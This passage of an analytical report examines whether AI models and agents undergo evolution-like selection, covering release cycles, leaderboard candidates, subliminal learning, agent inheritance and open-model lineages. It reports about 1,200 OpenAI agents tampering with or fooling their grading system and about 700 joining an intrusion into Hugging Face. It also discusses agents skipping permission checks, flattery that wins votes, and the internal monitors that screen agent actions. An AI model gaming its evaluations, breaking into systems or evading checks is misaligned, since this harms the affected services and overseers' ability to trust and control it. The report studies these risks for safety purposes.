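Models also stay in use long after they lose the lead. GPT-5 led for 61 days, but TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists 11 December 2026 as the date OpenAI shuts it down for developers, 16 months after its release and after eight newer OpenAI flagships. If a generation is the time new models take to largely replace old ones among users, it probably lasts closer to a year than to seven weeks.

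### New models and point releases

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training, produces a base model that can predict text. The later stages, called post-training, teach it to follow instructions, reason and behave in a certain way. Developers can build several releases from one base model, so two flagship models may be closely related or may share no weights.

OpenAI has published the most useful evidence on this. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), released figures for its base models' loss, a measure of how well they predict unseen text, where lower is better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, called this rare transparency from OpenAI, and no comparable series exists for its main rivals. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and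 0.91 for GPT-4.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Users saw great improvements during that time, which at OpenAI must have come mostly from post-training.

At least three OpenAI flagships since GPT-4 seem to have had new base models. GPT-4o used a different tokenizer, the program that cuts text into pieces for the model, and changing it normally means pretraining again. GPT-4.5 was a larger model. GPT-5.5 also had a new base, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5*. GPT-6.2 Astra is probably a fourth. Its knowledge runs to 18 May 2026, almost a month after OpenAI released GPT-5.5, so OpenAI must have trained it on newer data, although it may have continued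 from an older base.

The evidence is not fully consistent. On thezvi's reading, OpenAI's base models began improving again with GPT-5.3, before the supposed full retraining, and GPT-5.5's loss is close to GPT-4.5's. OpenAI may have made GPT-5.3 by pretraining an existing base for longer. The comparison is also less reliable because the change of tokenizer may affect the scores and OpenAI's test collection is small.

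For OpenAI, the low count is about four generations since GPT-4 and the high count is 14. Over 45 months, that gives a generation time of about 11 months or about three months, respectively. Anthropic and Google disclose too little to make the same estimates. Counting whole version numbers would give roughly four generations for each of them too, but companies choose those numbers partly for marketing. *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (International Business Times, 2026) reported that OpenAI's president called GPT-6 Astra a "generational leap", but the phrase did not refer to a generation in the biological sense. Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, the second with fewer safeguards.

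The difference between four and 14 rounds matters most for traits with a moderate advantage. By the spread formula, a trait that a fifth of models have, with a 10 per cent advantage per round, reaches 27 per cent after four rounds and 49 per cent after 14. With a twofold advantage, it reaches 80 per cent after four rounds. These figures assume perfect copying and ignore chance. Ignoring chance is very generous in a population of three to five developers.

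Even four may be too many, because selection acts on a series of releases only when there are alternatives to discard. If OpenAI had built exactly one candidate for each release and improved it on purpose, there would have been 14 rounds of directed change without any selection, as in Harris's tree where every program designs a single successor.

### Candidates the public never sees

Developers build alternative versions of a model. They save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training, and they often try several kinds of post-training on the same base model. Companies rarely reveal how many versions they compare, but a public leaderboard accidentally exposed some of them.

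Chatbot Arena shows users two anonymous answers to the same question and asks which they prefer. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site let some companies test unreleased models under false names and publish only the scores they liked. In March 2025, just before it released Llama 4, Meta had 27 such models on the main leaderboard and another 16 on the leaderboard for images, 43 in total. Google had ten between January and March, one small company had one, and university laboratories had none. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, and they acknowledge this.

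This is selection in the strict sense, because people's preferences decide which variant a company keeps. Singh and colleagues write that developers commonly have several final candidates of similar quality, and that a clear lead on a leaderboard can settle the choice. That lead could come from a disposition that wins votes, such as flattery.

Adding candidates increases the effect of selection only modestly. The best of 27 draws from a bell curve averages 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.54 for the best of ten. In the earlier worked case, having 27 candidates instead of ten would raise the expected shift per round from 0.15 to 0.20 standard deviations. The company still keeps only one candidate, so the result of each round still varies by chance.

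That choice also depends partly on luck. Singh and colleagues entered the same Cohere model twice under different names, and the two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap could easily arise by chance. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. When candidates are this close, a company that picks the highest scorer is selecting partly on noise, which later models can't inherit.

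Testing more candidates does not add generations. Meta's 27 models competed within a month, but its next frontier model, Muse Spark, did not appear until April 2026, a year after Llama 4. The contest was at most one round in a year-long cycle, and may have been less, because the leaderboard's rules did not require the company to release the winning version.

### What passes to a successor

A release can inherit dispositions from an earlier one through the weights if they share a base model, but only through the training materials if the base is new.

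Some of those materials are data and methods. A company that has paid for a million graded answers has good reason to reuse them, along with the instructions it gave the graders. If the graders preferred flattering answers, each new model can learn to flatter even if it shares no weights with the previous one. Because OpenAI's base models changed so little before 2026, dispositions probably passed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 mainly through its post-training methods.

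Training on users' preferences can also teach a model their tastes directly. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned models on different data mixtures and found that raising the share of Chatbot Arena data from zero to 70 per cent lifted the win rate on a test of similar questions from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. The change made little difference on other tasks. A company that reuses such data passes on past users' preferences, including ones that nobody meant to teach.

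Methods also spread between companies. OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, in September 2024. By the following spring, Anthropic's and Google's flagships were reasoning models too. Rivals can evidently reproduce a capability quickly once its benefits are public, though a private grading practice is harder to copy.

Other routes involve the models themselves:

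- **Written specifications.** OpenAI and Anthropic publish long documents that describe how their models should behave. A company can copy the text perfectly into the next round of training, although the model may not follow it perfectly. People revise these documents on purpose, so most changes to them are directed.
- **Distillation.** Developers train one model to imitate another's answers, usually to make a small model behave like a large one. This transfers tone and habits along with ability.
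- **Shared weights.** Some companies release their weights for others to build on. AIAIAI.FYI's *Models & labs* reports that the American company Cognition trained its coding model SWE-2.1 on a base from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.
- **Text written by earlier models.** The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* puts the share of public code contributions on the site GitHub that come from Anthropic's Claude Code at 4.5 per cent. Any developer that trains on public code now trains partly on Claude's work, whether or not it wants Claude's habits.

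The last route also makes competitors' models more alike, which leaves selection among developers less variation to act on.

### Subliminal learning

A model may also pass on a trait through data that has no visible connection to the trait. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this subliminal learning. In a typical experiment, they told a "teacher" model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on the answers that contained only numbers. The student never saw the instruction about cats, but when asked for its favourite animal, it chose cats more often than before. The researchers found no such effect when the teacher and student came from different base models.

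If this happens in ordinary development, point releases would inherit more from their predecessors than developers intend. A company could filter every flattering sentence out of a model's answers, train the next version on what remained, and still pass on some of the tendency to flatter. Changing the base model would prevent this. Inheritance would therefore be strongest between point releases, which the low generation count leaves out.

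Later work suggests that the effect is too fragile to matter much. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiments on small models with public weights. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. Transmission was strongest with add-ons of intermediate size. It disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights, and it did not occur in Llama 3.1, one of the model families they tested.

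The trait also depended on the system prompt. A Qwen model named wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers before training. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, it named them in up to 50 per cent of answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only about 13 per cent without a system prompt. When the prompt introduced the model as ChatGPT in both training and testing, the figure reached 98 per cent. It fell below 1 per cent when the researchers then switched to the Qwen prompt.

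These tests measured animal preferences in models far smaller than any flagship, so they don't rule out the effect at the frontier. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in OpenAI's models, using a fine-tuning service whose method OpenAI does not disclose. Still, a company that retrains all of a flagship's weights is closer to the case where Nief and colleagues saw no effect. A successor is more likely to inherit traits through ordinary imitation, since it can learn flattery from flattering text without a hidden signal.

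Nobody has published an estimate of how heritable any disposition is in frontier models, though making one seems possible. Researchers could give the same questions to every flagship in the table that is still available and check whether models that flatter more than their rivals have successors that also do. The table contains about 40 pairs of predecessor and successor, enough for a rough answer.

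### Does disposition decide which models succeed?

Selection needs dispositions to affect which models people keep. The available evidence says more about capability and price.

OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence*, published in December 2026, studied how businesses used the company's models after three major releases, comparing 19 kinds of department, such as engineering and marketing. Departments tended to increase their use of frontier models faster where GPT-5.6 improved more on tests relevant to their work, with a correlation of 0.34. That correlation would mean that differences in measured capability account for about 12 per cent of the variation in growth, but with only 19 departments it could easily be due to chance. OpenAI says that other factors influence usage, but the study does not measure disposition. It also compares departments using one company's models rather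 than customers choosing between companies.

Leading on capability has not guaranteed commercial success. The Next Web reported in April 2026 that OpenAI had been alarmed since at least December, as Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion and OpenAI's position with business customers weakened. Yet OpenAI's models had led the index since 11 December, according to the scores in Epoch's table. Customers may have preferred Claude's manner, but they may equally have preferred its coding or the products Anthropic built around it.

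Many users do not choose their model. In November 2026 Google made Gemini 4 Hydrogen the default in its search engine's AI mode, and gave its paying subscribers Gemini 4 Neon in place of Argon. Decisions like these can give a model huge numbers of users regardless of its disposition.

GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November 2026, could provide a better test of how much customers care about disposition. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi calls it extremely capable but poor at working out what a user wants, and reports mostly negative reactions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the company had more work to do to make its models "nice to work with". Willison (2026) notes in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* that Astra has the same list price as Claude Fable 5.2 and scores about the same on one widely used index at comparable settings. If customers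 care a lot about disposition, Astra should lose ground.

But list prices alone don't show which model is cheaper to use, because the cost of a job also depends on how much text a model produces. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that Astra beat Fable 5.2 on a test of long tasks at a twentieth of the cost. Altman also promised to work on the problem in upcoming releases. If OpenAI fixes it before many customers leave, directed change will have acted faster than selection.

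Sales figures alone could not separate these causes. The most convincing data would come from experiments in which a company gives random groups of users versions of a model that differ only in disposition, then records who is still using it months later. Companies already run shorter tests like this. In one in 2025, a more flattering version of GPT-4o did better, though OpenAI soon withdrew it. Outsiders could estimate the strength of selection only if companies published the results, including the size of the effect. Without those results, researchers would need each model's usage over time, along with its price, capability scores, default placements and results on independent tests of disposition.

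### Is AI-led research shortening the cycle?

If AI systems take over the work of building their successors, past release dates will be a poor guide to future ones. According to an index Anthropic published in September 2026, Claude led under 1 per cent of the company's AI research in February and 26 per cent in August. Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings, and humans still supervise the work counted as led by Claude. The index also does not directly measure how long a release cycle takes.

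The release dates give some indication. This table shows the median gap before each flagship, grouped by the year of release.

| Developer | 2023–24 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 31 weeks | 10 weeks | About 8 weeks |
| Anthropic | 17 weeks | 11 weeks | 7 weeks |

Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) said that "AI releases are getting faster" when OpenAI released that model a week after Anthropic's latest. That is true, but most of the acceleration came before 2026, and in that period Claude led almost none of Anthropic's research by the company's own measure. Part of the 2026 fall in Anthropic's time between releases comes from its new Fable line, which it releases alongside the Opus line. The gaps between successive Fable models were 12 and 10 weeks. There are too few releases to rule out a modest effect from AI-led research, but a large one should be visible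 by now.

The amount of change in each release cycle has clearly increased. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that the loss of OpenAI's base models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. At OpenAI's typical release intervals, which have shrunk by about a fifth, each release now brings about six times as much improvement as in 2025. According to The Free Press Journal, OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term research and spending on computing power, and only partly to automation.

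Larger steps make each round of selection matter less compared with what the designers do, without adding more rounds. Similarly, directed search was faster than selection in Lo and Zhao's model. Pachocki expects that AI-led research could bring many advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. This would reduce selection's relative effect further unless it also shortened the release cycle.

Several parts of the release cycle are hard to shorten. The Next Web reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic now that Claude writes so much of it. Finding out which model customers prefer also takes time.

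Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, argues that public tests cannot reveal how much AI speeds up AI development and that only evidence from inside companies can. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers an earlier Anthropic report, warns that staff find it hard to judge such effects accurately in surveys, and that research could accelerate substantially well before AI fully automates it. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the available evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures by the companies. The most useful disclosures for counting generations would be when each company started training each flagship, which earlier model the flagship started from, and how many candidates the company rejected.

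## How many agents are deployed and whether their turnover counts

Developers release a new flagship model every few months, but copies of the current one start and finish sessions all day. If each session were a generation, AI systems would already have been through far more than the four to 14 generations counted for OpenAI since GPT-4. A session counts as part of a generation only if it passes something on and some sessions pass on more than others.

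### Agents in use

The best counts come from companies describing their own systems. Soni reported for Reuters in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. They made more than a billion decisions that month, roughly one per agent every 80 seconds. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* calls this the company's most-used internal platform, so the figure excludes agents on any other internal platforms and all those run by Anthropic's customers.

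Lo and Zhao cite OpenAI's report that it ran roughly 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow in September 2026. They also cite a capabilities test the same year in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents took part. Much of those agents' activity in the test went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the grading system, and about 700 of them joined an intrusion into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

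Figures for customers are less complete. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 interactive sessions of Claude Code, its programming agent, from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. These must be a small sample of all sessions, because they amount to fewer than two per person, while Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool.

Companies that sell agents also publish surveys and forecasts, but these do not measure how many agents are deployed. In a survey released by Anthropic, 57 per cent of organisations reported using agents for multi-stage workflows, and 81 per cent planned more complex uses in 2026. The first figure gives a firm with one agent the same weight as a firm with 10,000, and the second covers only plans, so neither can be converted into a number of agents. The measured counts cover too few companies to add up to a worldwide total.

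How fast agents turn over depends on how long each one runs. The best data are for turns, the stretches of work that Claude Code does before handing back to the user. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds and has stayed fairly stable, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Anthropic found that the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It didn't jump when new models came out, so Anthropic suspects there were causes besides new models, such as experienced users trusting the tool with bigger jobs.

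A session may contain many turns, and some agents work for days, but counting each turn as a generation could easily give an enormous total. A year contains about 700,000 turns of 45 seconds, and Anthropic's internal platform alone could run 30,000 of them at once.

### Zero heritability

The main objection to counting this way is that instances of one model share the same weights. They differ only because of their tasks and chance, and those differences end with the session, as in the tutoring sessions described earlier.

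A gardener who grows a hundred rose bushes from cuttings of a single plant faces the same problem. Some bushes will be taller because they get more light. But if she takes next year's cuttings only from the tallest, the new bushes will be no taller on average, because all the bushes are genetically identical.

The breeder's equation, R = h²S, makes the point exactly. Suppose a company runs a million agent sessions a day, scores each one for flattery, and uses only the most flattering tenth as the starting point for the next day. The chosen sessions average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so S is 1.75. If the sessions differ only in their tasks and in chance, h² is zero, and

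R = 0 × 1.75 = 0

Each daily round produces zero response, so the total response after a year is also zero, and it would still be zero if the sessions ran a thousand times faster or if there were a billion of them.

The result is very different if heritability is low but not zero. If 1 per cent of the differences between sessions comes from notes that the next day's agents read, R is 0.0175 standard deviations per day. After a year, the average has moved by about 6.4 standard deviations, provided that new variation keeps appearing. Fast turnover can therefore make up for weak inheritance, as long as there is some.

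For drift, too, 30,000 agents running on the same few models count as only a few variants, unless the agents carry something else that differs between them and persists.

A harmful disposition can still be widespread. If the 1,200 agents in OpenAI's test ran on one model, any tendency in its weights to tamper with grading was present in all of them from the start, without selection having to spread it. For the same reason, a developer who retrains the model can remove the tendency from every future instance at once.

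### What agents can pass on

Real agents do have some inheritance below the level of the model, and the table lists the main kinds. Its fidelity and speed entries are judgements based on how each kind works, and the speeds are for copying alone.

| What passes on | Who copies it | Fidelity | Speed of copying | Evidence of unequal copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompts | Businesses that run agents, and rivals who obtain the wording | Exact, if the copier has the text | Minutes | Little, because most prompts are private |
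| Saved memories | The agent, or software that gives its notes to later sessions | Exact for stored text, poorer for summaries | Seconds | Little, because most notes stay with one user or project |
| Skill files | Users and developers who share them | Exact until someone edits them | Minutes | Download counts can show it, but not the reason |
| Agent templates | Businesses that install a ready-made agent | Exact at first, then altered by each buyer | Minutes | Platforms hold the installation figures |
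| Fine-tuned weights | Developers who train a published model further | Exact for plain copies, partial after training | Minutes to copy, hours or weeks to retrain | Strong for open models |

**System prompts.** Prompts come closest to the textbook case of selection, as the earlier example of the tutoring businesses showed. But a new model can change the effect of a wording, which limits how long selection can act on it. Suppose businesses compare wordings every week, and one wording has a 10 per cent advantage per week. In the roughly ten weeks between flagship releases, the share of businesses using it would grow from 1 per cent to about 2.5 per cent. If the businesses kept the same model for a year, that share would reach 59 per cent.

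**Saved memories.** Some agents write notes about a user or a project and read them at the start of later sessions. A single user's notes don't compete with other notes, so changes to them are learning, not selection. Fidelity can also be poor when the agent repeatedly summarises its notes to save space. If each summary keeps 90 per cent of the details, about a third remain after ten rounds and about half a per cent after 50.

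Selection becomes possible when many agents read from a common store of notes, because they then reuse some notes more than others. The Next Web describes a project in which nine Claude agents proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings through a common forum. In 800 hours of combined work, they recovered 97 per cent of the task's performance gap. Two human researchers recovered 23 per cent in a week. The agents presumably built more on useful findings than on others, which would be selection among ideas within a few days. This selection would affect a disposition only if the notes also contained advice on how to behave, such as which checks to skip.

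A skill file is a set of instructions, sometimes with small programs attached, that an agent loads when a task calls for it. Thousands of people can use the same file, and it spreads independently of any one business's system prompt. Suppose one file tells a programming agent to go ahead without asking for confirmation. Jobs finish sooner, so people pass the file on. With a twofold advantage each week over more cautious files, it would go from rare to nearly universal in 13 weeks, as in the earlier table. With a 10 per cent advantage, the same spread would take almost two years, and the file's host would have that long to remove it.

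An agent template bundles a prompt with tools, permissions and usually a choice of model. Buyers copy the whole bundle, which makes hitchhiking likely. If a template becomes popular because it connects well to accounting software, its default permissions will also spread, even if they let the agent make payments without approval and no buyer chose the template for that reason. Buyers who change the defaults weaken this inheritance.

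Fine-tuning can change a model's disposition more deeply than instructions can, and the change persists without a prompt. When a business fine-tunes a closed model through the developer's service, the new weights normally stay on the developer's servers, so nobody else can build on them. Lineages of fine-tuned models therefore form mainly among open models, whose weights anyone can download.

For the first four kinds, published usage data provide almost no evidence about selection on dispositions. One skill file may have more downloads than another because it is older or better advertised. To establish selection on caution, for example, researchers would have to compare files that do the same job equally well but differ in how often they make the agent ask permission.

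### Family trees of open models

Much better records exist for open models. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. Developers who upload a model there can name the model they derived it from, and the researchers used these links to reconstruct family trees. Most links represent fine-tuning, small add-ons called adapters, or quantization, which compresses a model to run on cheaper hardware. A few models are merges of two or more parents, a rough equivalent of sexual reproduction.

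Some of the trees are nearly 40 generations deep. The site began recording creation dates in March 2022, about 41 months before the study appeared. If the deepest lineages began after that date, each generation took about a month or less on average. But one developer may have uploaded all the models in a lineage as successive versions, so 40 generations are not necessarily 40 rounds of selection.

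Most lineages are short. Laufer and colleagues counted 191,072 links between a parent and a fine-tuned child. Of those children, 40,922 (21 per cent) also have a recorded grandparent, and 10,965 (6 per cent) have a recorded great-grandparent. Downloads are also concentrated among models with few rounds of derivation. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 21 per cent of Hugging Face downloads were of models made by ordinary fine-tuning, while models with two or more rounds of derivation received 7 per cent.

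Some models are also copied far more than others. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 recorded descendants over five generations. Of its 18 direct offspring, 13 were quantized copies and five were fine-tunes. Only two of the fine-tunes had offspring. Across the whole site, the counts in the study imply that a fine-tuned model shares its parent with about 1,250 others on average, which can happen only if a few parents account for a large share of the offspring.

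Heavy use does not guarantee descendants. The most downloaded model on the site detected explicit images, but the one with the most descendants was FLUX.1-dev, an image generator. Session or download counts would therefore be poor estimates of evolutionary fitness.

#### Resemblance between relatives

Laufer and colleagues measured inheritance by comparing the models' metadata, which are short structured records of details such as task, languages and licence. Their main measure compares the terms in two records and gives more weight to rare ones. Models from the same family were much more alike than randomly chosen pairs. Parents and children were more alike than grandparents and grandchildren, as expected if traits pass down and gradually change.

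Sibling models, fine-tuned from the same parent, resembled each other more than they resembled the parent. If each had inherited the parent's traits with a few random changes, siblings would differ more from each other than from the parent, because each would have its own changes. Laufer and colleagues conclude that the changes are fast and directed, with many fine-tunes changing in the same way.

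Suppose that each child independently keeps a given entry in its parent's record with probability p, and that every change leads to the same new entry. A parent and child then match with probability p, and two siblings match with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is larger only when p is below one half. Licences change in only about 15 per cent of cases, which would make parents and children match 85 per cent of the time and siblings about 75 per cent, so licences alone can't explain why siblings match more often. Either other entries change in most fine-tunes, or whole families change together.

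The resemblance between sibling models is good evidence about how people document models but weak evidence about how the models behave, because training software that writes the same tags into every record could produce it without making the models behave alike. About 30 per cent of derivative models have documentation containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". Laufer and colleagues also warn that changes to the site have altered what developers report.

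#### The direction of change

Individual traits also changed in consistent directions:

- Licences moved from restrictive or commercial terms towards permissive ones, or towards "copyleft" terms, which require derived work to stay equally open. The researchers could arrange the 20 commonest licences in an order that 84 per cent of changes followed. Some changes may have broken the terms of the parent's licence.
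- Languages moved from many towards a few, and above all towards English.
- Documentation became shorter. A parent's description was about twice as long as its child's.
- The listed task changed in 23 per cent of cases, and 95 per cent of the changes followed a single order, from basic tasks such as filling in missing words towards others such as classification.

Laufer and colleagues plausibly attribute these trends to pressures from the market and developers' habits, but such pressures need not work through selection. The trends in licences, languages and documentation are all differences between parents and offspring, so they belong to the second term of the Price equation, not the covariance term, which measures selection.

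For example, suppose half of all models have permissive licences and every model has exactly four offspring. If developers give a permissive licence to a fifth of the offspring of restrictively licensed models, the permissive share rises from 50 to 60 per cent in one generation. Selection contributes nothing to this rise, because every model has the same number of offspring.

If the measured 15 per cent chance of a new licence held at every step, about half of lineages would keep the original licence through four generations, and fewer than one in 500 would keep it through 40. A trait that changes this often can't accumulate small advantages over many generations unless something keeps pushing it in the same direction.

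The study examined metadata and documentation but never tested the models or compared their weights, so it provides no evidence about the dispositions that matter for safety. It also relies on links that developers chose to record, and it treats the different sizes of one company's model as unrelated. But researchers could use the same trees to run the heritability test suggested earlier for flagships, with a few hundred parent-child pairs. They could also estimate selection by checking whether more flattering models had more offspring than less flattering ones of similar age, size and ability. The results would apply to open models but not to the closed models at the frontier.

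### Whether sideways copying makes biological rates irrelevant

In all these cases, people do most of the choosing. Remmelt Ellen and Forrest Landry, who write about AI safety, argue that a future AI could evolve without people choosing, and that the slow pace of biological evolution would then be no guide to how fast the AI would evolve.

Their argument concerns what they call fully autonomous AI, a system that maintains and replaces its own hardware. They describe even a single such system as a population of parts that wear out, need replacing, and store different code. Code that helps its hardware last, or that gets copied into more hardware, becomes more common. Denying that any evolution would happen requires assuming that none of an astronomical number of variants ever had the slightest advantage.

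Ellen and Landry give several reasons to expect this evolution to be fast:

- Humans take about two decades to produce a new generation, but factories might produce new hardware in days.
- Code can move sideways between existing machines, anywhere on Earth, within seconds. It doesn't have to wait for a new machine, just as bacteria can pick up useful genes from their neighbours without reproducing.
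- The system's own learning constantly produces new code, and does so far more intelligently than random mutation.

They expect the process to lead to human extinction within at most hundreds of years, because machines and people need different physical conditions. But their main support for this timescale is a projection of energy use. If the growth of the past thousand years continued, waste heat would make the Earth's surface hot enough to melt lead in under 400 years. The projection doesn't include generation time, heritability or strength of selection, and Ellen leaves it to others to calculate actual rates.

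We can learn little about software from rates per year in animals, but more from rates per generation, because the same formula describes spread in DNA and in code.

Sideways copying, like Hendrycks's second-by-second versions, shortens a round of selection only if variants are compared just as quickly. Very fast copying can even hinder selection, because once every machine in a network has the same code, there are no differences left to select.

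Ellen and Landry also object to assuming a fixed advantage, such as the 3 per cent that Yudkowsky used in his calculations. One copy of the sickle-cell gene, for instance, protects people against malaria but is no help where malaria is absent. Their criticism is fair, but it doesn't imply faster evolution. When the direction of an advantage keeps changing, as it did for the Galápagos finches, many rounds of selection may produce little net change.

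#### Error correction and weak selection

One critic accepts that a very large system might eventually consist of code that is good only at spreading itself. But he expects selection to be so weak, and a superintelligent AI to be so good at minimising errors, that the effect might not be measurable before the Sun explodes. Others add that computers already copy software almost perfectly, that redundant copies could protect an AI's goals, and that any important changes would be intentional.

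The critics' case depends mainly on error correction, because weak selection would not be enough by itself to support it. The Sun has about five billion years left, or 1.8 trillion daily rounds. If chance played no part, a variant with an advantage of only one part in 200 billion could go from 1 per cent to 99 per cent of the population in that time.

Error correction can be very effective against small advantages. Suppose a variant leaves 1 + s copies for every copy that the standard version leaves, and a checking system finds and restores a fraction r of the variant's copies each round. The variant spreads only if

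(1 + s)(1 − r) > 1

Restoring just over 1 per cent of the copies per round would in effect stop a variant with a 1 per cent advantage from spreading. The system has to restore more than 9.1 per cent if the advantage is 10 per cent, and more than half if it is twofold. The checks can be imperfect, but they have to continue for as long as new variants appear.

Ellen replies that this works for simple faults but not for the changes that matter. A computer can detect a flipped bit by comparing it with a stored copy. But a learning system's code is supposed to change, so a difference from the copy no longer indicates an error. Someone has to judge whether the new code will cause harm in situations it hasn't yet encountered. A neural network may also behave well until a particular input triggers harmful behavior, and that input can be practically impossible to find in advance.

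The disagreement is therefore mostly about r for changes a system learns. If checks can recognise even a modest share of harmful changes, the critics are right about variants with small advantages. If some harmful changes are undetectable, r is zero for those, and even a slight advantage could spread them over enough rounds. Freezing the parts of the code that hold a system's goals would avoid the problem, but Ellen doubts that such a system could adapt well enough to survive on its own.

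Today's agents do not maintain their own hardware, and people can compare their weights with a stored copy. The nearest existing equivalent of learned code is the notes, prompts and skill files that agents use. Developers check agents mainly by watching what they do. According to Mint, an automated monitor screens every action on Anthropic's platform before it takes effect. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and staff see about 50 of them. Soni reports that the first monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000 in August, or at least 21,000 in total.

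Those figures can't estimate r, because blocking an action doesn't necessarily delete the note or skill file that prompted it. The relevant figure would be the share of harmful notes and files that a company removes before other agents copy them.

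## Experiments that put AI agents under selection

Download counts don't show why some prompts and skill files spread, but in laboratory experiments researchers decide which agents to copy, and they record every round. In most of these experiments, the model's weights stay fixed and the agents inherit text, such as a strategy or a system prompt.

### The donation game

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had 12 agents play a game that rewards mutual generosity. Each agent starts with 10 units. In each of 12 rounds, the agents pair up and one agent in each pair decides how much to give the other, which receives double that amount. Donors see how generous the recipient and its earlier partners have recently been. No two agents meet twice, so a donor can't expect the recipient to give anything back. If every donor always gave everything, the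 average agent would finish with 30,720 units, but each agent does better in the short run by keeping what it has.

After the game, the six richest agents survive and six new ones replace the rest. Each new agent reads the survivors' strategies and scores, then modifies those strategies to make its own. The experiment lasts ten generations. Each of the nine changes of generation replaces half the agents, which amounts to replacing the whole population four and a half times.

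The outcome depended on the base model, with five runs for each. Average resources rose across generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but fell in all five GPT-4o runs. Several Gemini 1.5 Flash runs improved and then collapsed. One first-generation Claude strategy opened by giving 40 per cent, while one from the tenth generation opened by giving 62 per cent and gave less to agents that had been stingy. The equivalent GPT-4o strategies from the first and tenth generations opened by giving 20 and 6 per cent.

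Starting conditions may also have mattered. Cooperation failed to develop in two of the five Claude runs, where first-generation donations averaged 44 and 47 per cent. In the three successful runs, they averaged 50, 53 and 54 per cent. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation cannot develop if initial donations are below some threshold. That is plausible, but with only five runs, the three successful ones would have the three highest starting averages by chance one time in ten, even if starting donations had no effect.

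It is also unclear how much of the change came from selection. Suppose donations average 50 per cent in one generation, the survivors average 52, and the newcomers then average 58. If the survivors don't change, the new average is 55. By the Price equation, two of the five points come from selection, because the survivors were more generous than the generation as a whole. The other three come from how the newcomers rewrote the advice.

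Vallinder and Hughes saw signs of both effects. In the best Claude run, survivors were more generous than discarded agents in six generations, compared with two in the best GPT-4o run. Ten coin tosses give six or more heads 38 per cent of the time, so this is weak evidence of selection. Claude's newcomers were often more generous than the survivors they learned from, while GPT-4o's were often less generous. The two models may simply differ in how they rewrite strategies. The agents were also told that the best-performing half would survive, so they could plan for it.

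### Controls that separate the causes

Selection, rewriting and chance can all move a population's average, and different controls isolate them.

| Control | What the researchers do | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Random survival | Choose survivors and parents by lot, but copy and rewrite as before | How far rewriting alone moves the population |
| No inheritance | Choose by score, but start every new agent from the original text | Whether the change needs to accumulate from round to round |
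| Uninformed rewriting | Hide the rules and scores from the model that rewrites the text | Whether the change depends on planning |
| Repeated runs | Start again several times under the same rules | How much the result varies by chance |

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) used all of these except the no-inheritance control. In each run, 20 agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers for 25 rounds. Only their system prompts differed. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 per answer. In one market a wrong answer cost 500, while in the other errors were free but each token (a word or part of a word) the agent wrote cost 1.

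When an agent went bankrupt, it left the market, and Claude created a replacement by rewriting the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. Claude was told to vary the prompt but was given no information about the market. The agents received no feedback and had no memory, so neither they nor the model rewriting their prompts could plan for the payment rule.

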